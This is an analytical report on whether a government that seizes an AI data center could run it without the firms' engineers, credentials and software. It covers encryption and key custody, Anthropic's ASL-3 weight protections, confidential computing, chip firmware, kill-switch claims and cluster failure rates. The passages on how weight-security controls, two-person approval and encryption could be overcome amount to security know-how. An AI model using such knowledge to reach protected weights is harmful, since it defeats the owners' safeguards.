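# Whether requisitioned AI compute is usable without its owners' engineers and software

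## What a government gets when it takes an AI cluster

Requisition is a government's compulsory taking of property or its use, usually with compensation. Governments at war have requisitioned ships, trucks and factories. An AI cluster, a set of thousands of AI chips networked to work on one job or many, is a newer candidate. In an emergency, a government might want one to run an AI model for its own purposes, to build a new one, or to stop someone else from doing either. It is disputed whether a government could do more than stop the machines, because the firms that made the cluster productive also supplied its software, passwords and engineers, which a government does not automatically acquire when it takes the building.

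Suppose that officials lawfully take over a site with 100,000 AI chips. The owner does not resist, and its staff hand over the keys and go home. The equipment is undamaged, the cooling works, and the chips are still running the previous night's job. The officials can end that job by cutting the power, but to run a different one they need much more than physical access to the site.

### What productive use requires

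AI clusters do two main kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips process a very large amount of data and adjust a model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model performs well. The first and largest stage, pretraining, keeps many chips working in step on one job for weeks or months. Inference runs a finished model to answer requests. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that training historically dominated spending on computing, and that inference and continuing research now appear to take a growing share. Inference works better close to users, because distance delays the answers, while training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A newly seized cluster might be doing either or both.

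Productive use of either kind draws on most of the following:

- Site and power: the building, its grid connection and its cooling keep the chips running. Large AI data centers often need electricity on the scale of gigawatts.
- Working hardware: the chips do the arithmetic, the network carries results between them, and storage holds data and saved work.
- Administrative access: passwords, cryptographic keys and accounts let a person command the machines. Much of this authority sits in the control plane, the administrative systems through which an operator runs its machines, and the control plane is often in another building.
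- Cluster software: a scheduler assigns jobs to machines and restarts them after failures, and other programs watch for faults and move data about.
- Training or inference code: with training code the chips turn data into a model, and with inference code they turn a request into an answer.
- Weights: together with running code, these numbers make up a usable model.
- Data: a model learns from text, images, computer code and records of how people used earlier models.
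- People: engineers diagnose faults, choose what to run and hold tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes from practice and that nobody has written down.

Few jobs need everything on the list. Serving an existing model to users requires its weights and inference code, but not the training data. Pretraining from scratch requires data and training code, but no weights. Continuing the previous user's unfinished training run requires the most, because it needs that user's own code and data as well as the latest checkpoint, a saved copy from which the run can resume. Some missing parts have public substitutes. For instance, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, though it may not be as good as the one the cluster ran before.

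Brookings lists specialized chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights among the valuable assets in an advanced AI data center that spies and thieves might want. A government that requisitions the data center may find all four there but be able to use only the chips, or possibly none of them.

### Owner, operator and tenant

A cluster often involves several firms, although the phrase "the owner's staff" in the example implies only one. The owner holds title to the machines, the operator runs them, and the tenant uses them for its work.

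Sometimes the company that owns a data center also develops the AI models trained there. SpaceX, which merged with the AI developer xAI in February 2026, has trained its Grok 5 model at its own Colossus II data center. SpaceX also rents out capacity. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, access to capacity across Colossus II and the older Colossus site for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that Willison (2026) quoted. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) described a similar rental to Google. Officials who took these sites from SpaceX could find the work of competing laboratories there.

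A single AI data center could involve one firm that owns the building, another that owns the chips, a third that runs the site and a fourth that owns the model. Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, 2026). Under its newer approach, Anthropic leases chips directly and places them in dedicated facilities that other firms, such as Fluidstack, run for it. *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* (Dina, 2026) reports that the financial group Macquarie and Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, will own and fund a further group of US data centers, for which Anthropic will pay rent.

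A requisition order against a cluster's owner reaches the owner's property, which does not include a tenant's code and weights. The tenant's engineers may work in another city and never have visited the site. The tenant does not necessarily depend on the site either. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so losing one site would reduce its capacity but leave it with its models. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off SpaceX's clusters would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, reconfigured systems and slower service. That estimate concerned a contract that either side can end on 90 days' notice, and officials requisitioning a cluster might give less.

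### Legal jurisdiction and practical control

A government that takes over a data center may have even less control of its machines when the operator is foreign. States claim jurisdiction on several grounds, including territory and nationality, so the country where the data center stands and the operator's home country can both claim authority over the same machines.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) catalogs 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and records the nationality of their operators. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, which the researchers used as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 27% by number and 56% by value. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for about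 half of the projects and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Still, they suggest that a host government that seized its most valuable data centers would in many cases be dealing with a US-based operator, which would also have to consider orders from the US government.

Richardson and colleagues argue that a claim of jurisdiction turns into actual control only with enforcement power, company cooperation and suitable international agreements. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) similarly says that control depends on ownership, supply chains and physical deployment as well as on where the data sits. The United States faces less conflict with other governments over clusters at home, since most of the large operators are American and it has jurisdiction over both them and their sites. It still needs the companies' cooperation,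 because a court ruling on who is entitled to a machine does not provide the password.

### What the government takes, and whom it meets

Seizing a company outright is the most extreme option a government has. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* focuses instead on who has custody of a model, who has access to it and who decides on its release, and notes that governments can impose licensing or priority access long before they take over a firm. For the narrower question of whether a cluster remains usable, it helps to separate four things a government may take.

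| What the government takes | What it gains | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The premises | Building, power supply, chips | Administrative access, software, weights, data, people |
| Control of the machines | The above, plus working credentials and the power to assign jobs | The tenant's code, weights and data; experienced staff |
| The firm's services | Results, from the firm's own staff on its own systems | Independent control of the means |
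| The whole firm | Whatever the firm owns, including code and weights, and its contracts | Staff who resign; buildings and chips that belong to others |

A government only needs to possess the premises to deny the cluster to its previous users. Most people who speak of seizing computing power probably imagine controlling the machines, which usually requires either getting credentials from someone or finding a way to do without them. A government can also take services, leaving everything in place and directing the output, for example through a priority-rated order, which a firm must accept and perform ahead of its other business.

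A government might try to take the whole firm rather than only its cluster, and Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, sketched a cheap way to attempt it. Two special shares of Anthropic carry effective control of the company but no claim on its economic value, so a government might take only those and owe far less than the $1.4 trillion at which the company then hoped to list. Porcaro called the approach fairly novel, thought a court might be skeptical of it, and added that engineers, who unlike the shares are not property, could leave.

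Comparing the proposal with Anthropic's leases also shows that a seized laboratory and a seized cluster may overlap very little. A government that took the Colossus site from SpaceX would have many chips but no right to Claude. If it took Anthropic's controlling shares instead, it would have Claude but would still be renting most of the hardware.

What a government gets also depends on the attitude of the firm that receives the order. A willing firm helps as it would help a good customer. A compelled firm works because of a legal duty or a threat. An absent firm has left and neither helps nor obstructs, as in the example at the start. An obstructive firm acts against the new holder by revoking credentials, deleting weights or withholding the documentation.

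Engineers who are forced to work for a government can deliver what was agreed while working more slowly than willing ones. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab (one that builds the most advanced models), imagines the government forcing a lab to retrain its model so that it no longer refuses certain requests. The lab complies, but the work takes twice the usual time, late nights become rarer, and three or four senior people leave over a month. This is one former insider's guess at how colleagues would behave. An official who receives the model on the agreed terms has no easy way to tell how much sooner a keen team would have delivered it.

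A company's willingness to work for the government also depends on the job. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a term that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Yet according to The Cairo Review, the same company has brought Claude into classified government systems and placed engineers inside the National Security Agency.

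Staff and management can also disagree. During the same dispute, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter asking their employers to refuse to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human control, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Even if a chief executive had signed an agreement, those employees might not have cooperated. When a cluster has a separate owner, operator and tenant, each may respond differently, so the owner may cooperate fully while the tenant wipes its files.

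### The strong claim and its rival

One view holds that seized hardware accomplishes nothing on its own, because the expertise to use it is scarcer than the chips, which money can buy. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood (2024) made a related case against government-run AI in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He argued that AI needs specialists whose skills are quite unlike those of ordinary government IT staff, that public salaries are too low to hire them, and that the public sector cannot do the work on its own. jhallard goes further and holds that much of a laboratory's most valuable knowledge is tacit, so nobody can seize it and pass it on. jhallard gives the example of Meta, which hired leading researchers from rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars but by early 2026 had still not regained a place beside the top American laboratories.

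These arguments are about building leading AI or staying among the leaders. Lockwood was writing about a public program that would have to assemble its own systems, whereas a government that requisitions a cluster starts with machines that were already working. It might also want something much more modest than a leading model.

The opposing view is that another team can take over a cluster, because AI chips are general-purpose within their field and many organizations already know how to use them. The same former insider also makes a version of this argument, saying that new chip orders take months or years to arrive, but a government could repurpose existing capacity within weeks, provided that the laboratory receiving it "can actually stand it up and use it". In this account, a competing laboratory would know at once how to integrate more chips. The two views therefore differ on whether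 the experienced team needed to run the cluster has to be the owner's.

Both sides of this question could cite Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis site. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, reported from Bloomberg's account that SpaceX rented out the site after failing to make it work for its own models. Its engineers had run into delays connecting the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and aging network equipment and a mixture of Nvidia chip generations added to the problems. So SpaceX could not get the use it wanted from its own machines, even with full ownership, full access and its own staff. Anthropic then agreed to pay more than a billion dollars a month for access to SpaceX's clusters. But Anthropic had a contract and SpaceX's help, so the episode doesn't show whether a cluster is usable without its owner's help. SpaceX's trouble also seems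 to have been specific to one job, connecting distant sites to work on Grok.

Whether a government can use the cluster without its owners' engineers and software may therefore depend on the task. Running a downloaded open-weight model for a few thousand civil servants is far easier than resuming somebody else's pretraining run. Keeping a model level with the best commercial ones is harder still, because those models keep improving. jhallard expects that a model obtained under pressure would fall behind the leading closed models within a quarter. The time allowed may matter just as much. Officials with a year can recruit a team, bring in a rival laboratory or replace all of the cluster's software. If they have a week, they will rely on the people and passwords they can get by then.

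## Gaining administrative access to the machines, the weights and the chips' own software

A server accepts commands only from accounts its software recognizes. Officials who want to use a seized server have to get through several layers of control, and the owner, operator and tenant may each hold the credentials for different layers.

### From the server to the keys

Most data center servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that keeps working when the server is off. An administrator can use it to start the server remotely, update its firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and load a new operating system. The controller has its own password and usually its own network. Operators depend on these controllers because large sites have so many servers. A site with 100,000 chips, at eight chips to a server, has 12,500 servers. Someone who controls the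 management network can reset all of them from one desk, but without it each server has to be reset in person.

The operating system is the layer above the controller, and an administrator account there can install programs and read files. In a large cluster, few of these accounts have a fixed password that a departing employee could write down. Engineers typically log in through a central identity service, which checks who they are and grants access for a limited time.

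That service is part of the control plane, which may run outside the site. If it does and officials leave the site connected to the outside, the owner can remotely revoke accounts, stop jobs or delete files. If officials cut the connection, they may lock themselves out, because the servers can no longer confirm anyone's identity.

Reading the files is a separate problem, because operators commonly encrypt their storage and a server needs a key to read it. Good encryption cannot practically be broken by guessing the key, even with 100,000 AI chips. Large operators also tend to keep the keys away from the disks. A key service sends a key to a server after verifying the server's identity, and the most important keys stay inside hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that use a key without revealing it. Such a device might be in the same building, at the owner's headquarters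 or in another country. A tenant can also keep its own keys, in which case even the operator's most senior administrator may be unable to read the tenant's files.

A server in the middle of a job already has the keys it needs. Cutting the power ends its access to them, and it has to request them again when it restarts.

### Reinstalling and recovering

How much of this matters depends on whether the government wants the machines or what is stored on them.

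If the requisitioning authority needs only the machines, it can erase everything and start again. Its technicians reset the management controllers, wipe or replace the disks, install an operating system, drivers and a scheduler, and configure the network. On servers from an ordinary supplier, this doesn't require the owner's secrets, but it does require help from the supplier, which has the reset procedures, clean copies of the firmware and spare parts. If resetting one server by hand took ten minutes, twenty technicians working eight-hour days would need about 13 days to reset 12,500 servers, before running any jobs. Control of the management network would let them automate most of that work. jhallard's estimate of weeks seems reasonable for a fresh start, although jhallard assumed that a competent laboratory would be taking over the machines.

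The supplier cannot help officials recover the owner's weights, data and unfinished jobs, because the company that made the disks never had the keys to the files on them. Officials need the keys or a person who can make the key service release them. Without one of these, more technicians or more time will not help. A pretraining run is harder still to recover because its current state is spread across the memory of thousands of chips. An abrupt shutdown loses all progress since the last checkpoint, and the checkpoint is probably encrypted too.

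If a government wants both the machines and the weights stored on them, wiping the disks first would destroy the encrypted weights, and a key obtained later, perhaps under a court order, would be useless. It is safer to store the old disks and install new ones, though for a large cluster that could mean finding tens of thousands of them. A government that only wants a capable model can load an open-weight one and doesn't need to keep the old disks.

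### How laboratories guard their weights

AI laboratories have been making recovery harder, mostly to prevent theft. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

Several of these controls restrict the company's own staff. According to Anthropic's longer report on the same measures, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission expires automatically. In the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, every change needs a cryptographic signature and some need extra reviews. The report mentions encryption only briefly, as one of several standard practices.

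The control that Anthropic considers more unusual is a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, which works because weights are large. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, put Amazon's Ergo model at 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill about 1.1 terabytes at one byte each. If the connection were capped at, say, 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need more than 30 hours to copy a model of that size, giving the security team time to notice.

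That limit would hardly matter to a government in possession of the building, since it can carry the disks out. It also has no need for stealth, so alarms and monitoring lose most of their value. Encryption, however, is just as effective against a government as against thieves if the keys are held elsewhere.

Two-person approval also remains an obstacle. Anthropic's list of possible attacks includes coercing employees to assist. The company presumably had criminals and spies in mind, but an official who threatens one engineer with prosecution would still need a second engineer's approval. The approval system must also be working, and it may not be if the owner has shut it down or the site has lost its connection.

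Anthropic's 2025 standard explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and state programs that target the company specifically from the threats these measures are meant to stop. A capable intelligence agency might therefore get the weights. But it could attempt that without requisitioning anything, so the possibility is weak evidence of what possessing a cluster adds.

One measure Anthropic was considering could make a seizure easier. The company wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on airgapped networks, which have no connection to the outside world. An airgap keeps out remote thieves, but it also prevents an owner from deleting the weights remotely and requires more of the keys and authorized staff to be on site.

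The protections also cover clusters that Anthropic rents. Anthropic requires outside hosts to apply equivalent controls, including logical separation of systems and approval procedures for access to deployed models. A government that took over a host company and obtained all its staff's passwords might still be unable to access the tenant's weights.

### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption usually leaves data exposed during processing, because the processor has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted outside a protected area of the hardware, so that even the machine's administrator cannot read it. Before sending a key, the owner's system can require proof that the hardware is running exactly the software the owner approved, a check called remote attestation.

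Google uses the technique to offer its Gemini models in buildings that it does not control. In April 2026 NVIDIA announced a preview of Gemini on its Blackwell chips through Google Distributed Cloud, a version of Google's cloud that customers can install on their own premises. The customer's prompts and training data stay encrypted. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* reported that model owners can also guard their models against unauthorized access or tampering. A bank could therefore run Gemini on a server in its basement without ever being able to read the model's weights. A government that requisitioned the server could at best use Gemini as the bank had, and only while Google kept approving the software.

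Google DeepMind has applied a related idea to testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot that used cryptographically secure environments to make benchmarks of proprietary models more trustworthy. In all these cases, a model leaves its owner's custody for a limited purpose. It is much less clear how far laboratories use confidential computing on their own large training clusters, where they trust the operator more and care a great deal about speed.

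### Dependence on the chip maker

A wiped server still needs software from the company that made its AI chips. A driver lets the operating system use the chip, a compiler translates AI programs into the chip's instructions, and firmware runs on the chip itself. The three main American families of AI chips differ in how much of this software an outsider can obtain and how many outsiders have experience using it.

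| Chips | Outside customers on their own sites, December 2026 | Software that outsiders can get | What stays with the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPUs | Many | Drivers, the CUDA programming tools and PyTorch, an open-source AI framework | Much of the CUDA source code, firmware source code, signing keys |
| Google TPUs | A few, since the second quarter of 2026 | The JAX framework and the XLA compiler, both open source | Firmware source code, the systems that run Google's own clusters |
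| Amazon Trainium | Only in installations that Amazon operates; direct sales begin in 2027 | The Neuron programming tools, partly open source | Firmware source code, Amazon's own server and network designs |

Nvidia's chips are the easiest to restart because so many organizations already run them without a cloud provider. But they can be harder to restart where the owner built the systems around them. In December 2026 Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said that it had built the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add 2 million more over two years. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported that Garman's selling points were Amazon's Nitro security system and its proprietary EFA networking. An engineer who had run Nvidia clusters elsewhere might recognize little in an AWS building besides the GPUs. Because the owner of such a site is also the supplier,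 the new holder may need the owner's help even to wipe the machines and start again, which it would not need with servers from an ordinary manufacturer.

Until 2026 the same was true of practically every TPU, because Google kept the chips largely within its own cloud. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google would begin delivering TPUs to selected customers' data centers (Futuriom, *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service*, 2026). The first systems arrived in the second quarter, although Google expects most of the revenue from these agreements in 2027 (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*). Anthropic is among the buyers (IEEE ComSoc, *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*). By October, Google was also offering the systems through Oracle and the infrastructure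 company Crux AI.

These customers buy more than a chip. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, described a TPU system as hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking, "the whole thing assembled as a system", in remarks quoted in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026). Each delivery to an outside site creates some people beyond Google who know how to keep the machines running, but there are not many yet, so a government would have few places to look for a substitute TPU team. Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, but they start on Google's own cloud, where Google looks after the hardware. Gardizy's *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say ‘No’ to TPUs Amid Google’s Push* reported that executives of those three companies, which are among the best-known that rent out Nvidia GPUs, turned TPUs down in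 2026.

Trainium is the chip most closely tied to its maker. Amazon already places Trainium chips in other organizations' buildings through its AI Factories product. The customer supplies space, power and network connections, while Amazon handles deployment and management, according to its *New AWS AI Factories transform customers' existing infrastructure into high-performance AI environments* (2025). Amazon compares an installation to a private AWS Region, its term for a self-contained group of data centers. So a ministry might own the building and have exclusive use of the chips while Amazon's staff kept administrative access.

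That will change when Amazon begins shipping Trainium to customers' own data centers in late 2027. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reported that Amazon's engineers were still testing the chips in buildings that AWS had not designed and with other makers' network equipment. Amazon has also built a tool that converts PyTorch programs into Trainium instructions, with some loss of efficiency. The startup Reactor began moving one model to Trainium in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, helped by a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. That is encouraging for a government that can wait a few months, but Reactor had Amazon's cooperation throughout.

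### Firmware, licenses and support

Chip makers commonly sign their firmware with a private key that only they hold, and the chip checks the signature before running the code. This protects customers from tampered firmware, but it also means that a new holder can install only versions the maker has released and depends on the maker to fix any faults in them. A cluster can keep running after the updates end, but its known faults will accumulate, along with security holes that others discover.

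Licenses are a smaller obstacle. Nvidia gives away its basic drivers and tools but charges for some software that large operators use, such as programs for dividing one GPU among several users. The previous customer's license may not transfer to a government, and some products check for a valid license while they run. If Nvidia cooperated, it could solve this within a day.

Support contracts matter more, because they provide replacement parts and people who know the equipment. When Amazon launched AI Factories, TechTarget's *AWS AI Factories target hybrid cloud AI infrastructure* quoted an analyst who said that installing and maintaining hardware at customers' sites takes "boots on the ground" and wondered whether AWS could match established suppliers at this work. Even a willing manufacturer may not have enough technicians available when a government asks for help.

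Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all American companies, which gives the US government a considerable advantage over other governments because it can bargain with them or try to compel them. If a foreign government seized a cluster on its own soil, US law might forbid the chips' maker to send even a firmware update.

### Remote disabling and location checks

Nvidia denies that its hardware would let a maker or an owner switch the cluster off remotely. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had summoned its executives over possible tracking functions in the H20 chip, the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which says its GPUs contain none of these. The statement was also aimed at US policymakers, who were considering requirements for tracking or disabling features in chips. Nvidia urged them to drop the idea, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and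 kill switches in GPUs* reported. The denial is weaker evidence than an inspection would be, and Nvidia had a market in China to protect. However, a secret switch would be ruinous for Nvidia if anyone found it.

Nvidia distinguished hardware controls from optional software that can locate or wipe a device. Users can turn such software on or off, according to PC Perspective's summary of the argument, *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025). In a data center, whoever has administrative access makes that choice. Officials who have just arrived might not know which functions the previous operator had left on.

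The US government has worried about the same danger in models it uses by agreement. During its dispute with Anthropic, government lawyers argued that the company could disrupt military operations by cutting off access to Claude or sending harmful updates. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), Anthropic executive Ramasamy replied in a court declaration that the company "does not maintain any back door or remote ‘kill switch’" and that its staff could not log into the Pentagon's systems. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court it could neither see nor shut down its models once the Pentagon had deployed them.

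Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a copy that runs inside systems other people administer. It does not apply to a requisitioned commercial cluster, where the previous operator can shut the machines down through its control plane until the new holder replaces the control plane or persuades the operator to hand it over. In an AI Factory, which NVIDIA describes as "operated by AWS", Amazon could presumably stop the machines with its ordinary management tools, without any hidden feature in the chips.

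## Keeping a large cluster running: power, cooling, networks and constant failures

A new holder with working credentials can start a job on a seized cluster. Keeping the job running is harder, because some part of a 100,000-chip cluster fails about every half hour. One failed chip can halt a large training run, whereas a service that answers users' requests loses only a small part of its capacity.

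### The daily work and who does it

Site technicians keep power and cooling within limits, replace failed chips, disks and cables, and restart servers that no longer answer remote commands. Training jobs can make this work harder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes tens of thousands of GPUs raising or lowering their power use at once, for example when all of them paused to save their work. It also reports that midday heat changed training speed by 1–2%.

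Network engineers maintain the switches, cables and network cards that carry data between chips. A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs often fills several buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that a message between buildings in Meta's network takes about 30 times as long as one within a rack, a cabinet of servers. Engineers therefore have to place the parts of a job that exchange the most data close together.

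Reliability engineers keep jobs running by watching for failures, finding the faulty machine and restarting the work. They also schedule stops for maintenance, because new training hardware needs frequent bug fixes, security patches and firmware updates (*TrainMover*, 2024). Meta had 47 planned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training.

Outside firms already do much of this work. In South Korea, five companies jointly ran a cluster of 504 Nvidia GPUs that trained a model called Solar Open in 2025. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Nvidia the hardware, VAST Data the storage and Lablup the scheduling software, while Upstage developed the model. The AI developer Reflection also relied on other companies when it trained its Beam model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection's own software tried to repair faulty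 servers by restarting them or cycling their power, and passed harder cases to the vendor. The company that provided the machines dealt with most power faults. If a government kept such contractors working, it would still have many of the people who know the site.

But some faults take several of these firms to fix. When the Korean group first ran Solar Open on 60 servers, starting a job took more than eight hours instead of a few minutes. Tests on two to four servers had shown no major problem, and each server's storage traffic looked ordinary. The companies found the cause only by lining up their separate records on one timeline. Together, the 60 servers were sending so many small, scattered requests that they overwhelmed the storage system's file index. Upstage's data files and VAST's storage settings both had to change before jobs could start in less than eight minutes. A new holder that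 had kept the storage contractor but lost the model's developers would have had only part of the evidence and part of the fix.

### Why one failed part can stop a training run

Large training runs are usually synchronous. Every chip works on its share of the same step, and the chips then exchange results before any of them begins the next. If one chip stops, the others stall. Standard training software cannot continue without the missing chip, so the operator has to end the job, replace the machine and restart every chip from the last checkpoint.

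A chip that merely slows down also delays all the others, and it may produce no error message. *MCCL* (2026) cites measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average.

If chips fail independently and at a constant rate, a job on twice as many chips fails twice as often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or one about every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per GPU, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 30 minutes.

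This happens even with very reliable parts. *MCCL* gives the example of a network link that lasts five years on average. A cluster with 100,000 such links would lose one about every 26 minutes.

Figures from other training runs are broadly similar. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in another Meta job, which ran on about 32,000 GPUs. The last column of the table scales each job's failure rate to 100,000 chips.

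| Job | Chips in use | Average time between interruptions | Same rate on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 480 | 56 hours | 16 minutes |
| Beam (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 17 minutes |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Another Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |

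The proportional rule is only a guide. Scaling from the failure rate of Meta's 32,000-GPU job gives a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues put the actual interval at 18 minutes. *TrainMover* cites another Meta figure: 1,024-GPU jobs run for an average of 7.9 hours before failing, while the Llama 3 rate would predict about 50 hours. Reported failure rates probably depend on the age of the hardware, how carefully operators run it and how they count failures.

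Most interruptions start inside the servers. In the 32,000-GPU job, faults in GPU memory caused 23% of the 678 interruptions, and faults in devices on the servers' internal PCIe connections caused 18%. Cooling caused two. Faults in the building are rarer but can affect far more machines at once. Several power events made Reflection's entire fleet unusable.

### Checkpoints and lost work

Because a failure sends the job back to its last checkpoint, an operator has to decide how often to save. Frequent saving takes up computing time, while infrequent saving means repeating more work after each failure. In 1974 John Young published a formula for the best compromise:

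*T* = √(2*CM*)

Here *T* is the interval between checkpoints, *C* the time needed to save one and *M* the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the cluster's time. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so repeated work takes up a further share of *T*/(2*M*). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal, which gives Young's formula.

Suppose saving takes one minute and failures come every 30 minutes. The best interval between saves is √60, or about 8 minutes. Saving and redoing lost work each take about 13% of the time, so the cluster loses about a quarter of its output, not counting the time spent restarting.

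Better software can remove most of this loss. If saving paused the job for only two seconds, the same calculation would give a loss of about 5%. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has gone further. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that copies the model's state into ordinary server memory, on the same machine and on others, while training continues. It can save after every step and slows training by less than 1%.

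A crew that saved checkpoints as rarely as it had on a smaller cluster could make almost no progress. For most of the Solar Open run, the operators saved a checkpoint every 133 minutes, although Young's formula gives 45. This hardly mattered, because failures were 56 hours apart and the total loss was only 2.2%. With failures every 30 minutes, a job on the same schedule would reach its next checkpoint about 1% of the time.

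### Restarts

Young's formula leaves out the time a restart takes. People or software have to notice the failure, find the faulty machine, bring in a spare, reconnect all the chips and load the checkpoint. At about 98,000 GPUs, this took Meta up to 10 minutes, even after its engineers had worked to shorten it. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that with a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time.

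Some steps become slower as the cluster grows. Si and colleagues found that Nvidia's standard communication library took more than four minutes to connect 96,000 GPUs. Above about 64,000, the system also dropped some connections without reporting an error. Meta's engineers discovered the dropped connections by simulating a huge cluster on ordinary processors. A team that had only worked with up to 10,000 GPUs would not have encountered this problem.

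A restarted job may also need time to regain its speed. Reflection's training run typically resumed within 10 minutes of a failure, but took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of normal speed. The company estimated that each restart lost roughly an hour in total. In 19 cases the job crashed again before it had recovered.

Such repeated crashes are where the simple approximation breaks down. It treats the time lost to each failure as small compared with the time between failures. If one simply added a 30-minute restart to the earlier example, the total loss would exceed 100%, which is impossible. A better calculation allows for failures during the restart, each of which forces the crew to begin it again. If *R* is the restart time, and failures are equally likely at every moment, the productive share of the time is:

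*T* / [*M* e^(*R*/*M*) (e^((*T*+*C*)/*M*) − 1)]

With one-minute checkpoints and failures every 30 minutes, the results are:

| Time to restart | Share of time spent on productive training |
|---|---|
| Instant | 76% |
| 10 minutes | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 28% |
| 60 minutes | 10% |

An hour-long restart would finish without another failure only about one time in seven. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *SPARe* that restarts can take up most of the training time on more than 100,000 GPUs, and that existing methods of handling failures are largely unsuited to this.

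An inexperienced crew could easily need more than an hour to recover from a failure. The Korean group were specialists working on their own system with the suppliers' help, but when they recovered from failures by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours. The longest was 53 hours, because some failures came at night or on weekends. Only 13 of 104 sessions that staff started by hand got as far as training. Once, nobody had renewed the GPU licenses after a hardware replacement, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster and automatic restarts failed for hours.

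A recovery time of 3.3 hours would rule out a synchronous run on 100,000 chips, but a smaller job could tolerate it. On 5,000 chips, at the Llama 3 failure rate, interruptions would come about every 10 hours and roughly two-thirds of the time would be productive. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained its Salamandra models on a new cluster. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that staff had to resubmit the job by hand after every interruption, and that the center completed a 7-billion-parameter model in 49 days of effective training. A government could fill a seized cluster with twenty 5,000-chip jobs, but its crew would typically be handling five or six recoveries at once.

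The calculation also assumes that failures occur at random, but some machines are much less reliable than others. Three of the Korean cluster's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the cases in which a server was left out of a large job. The operators often deliberately excluded a suspect server by giving it a small job of its own, so that the scheduler would pass over it. A new crew that cancelled those small jobs to free up capacity would put the slow servers back into the main run.

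### Automated diagnosis and recovery

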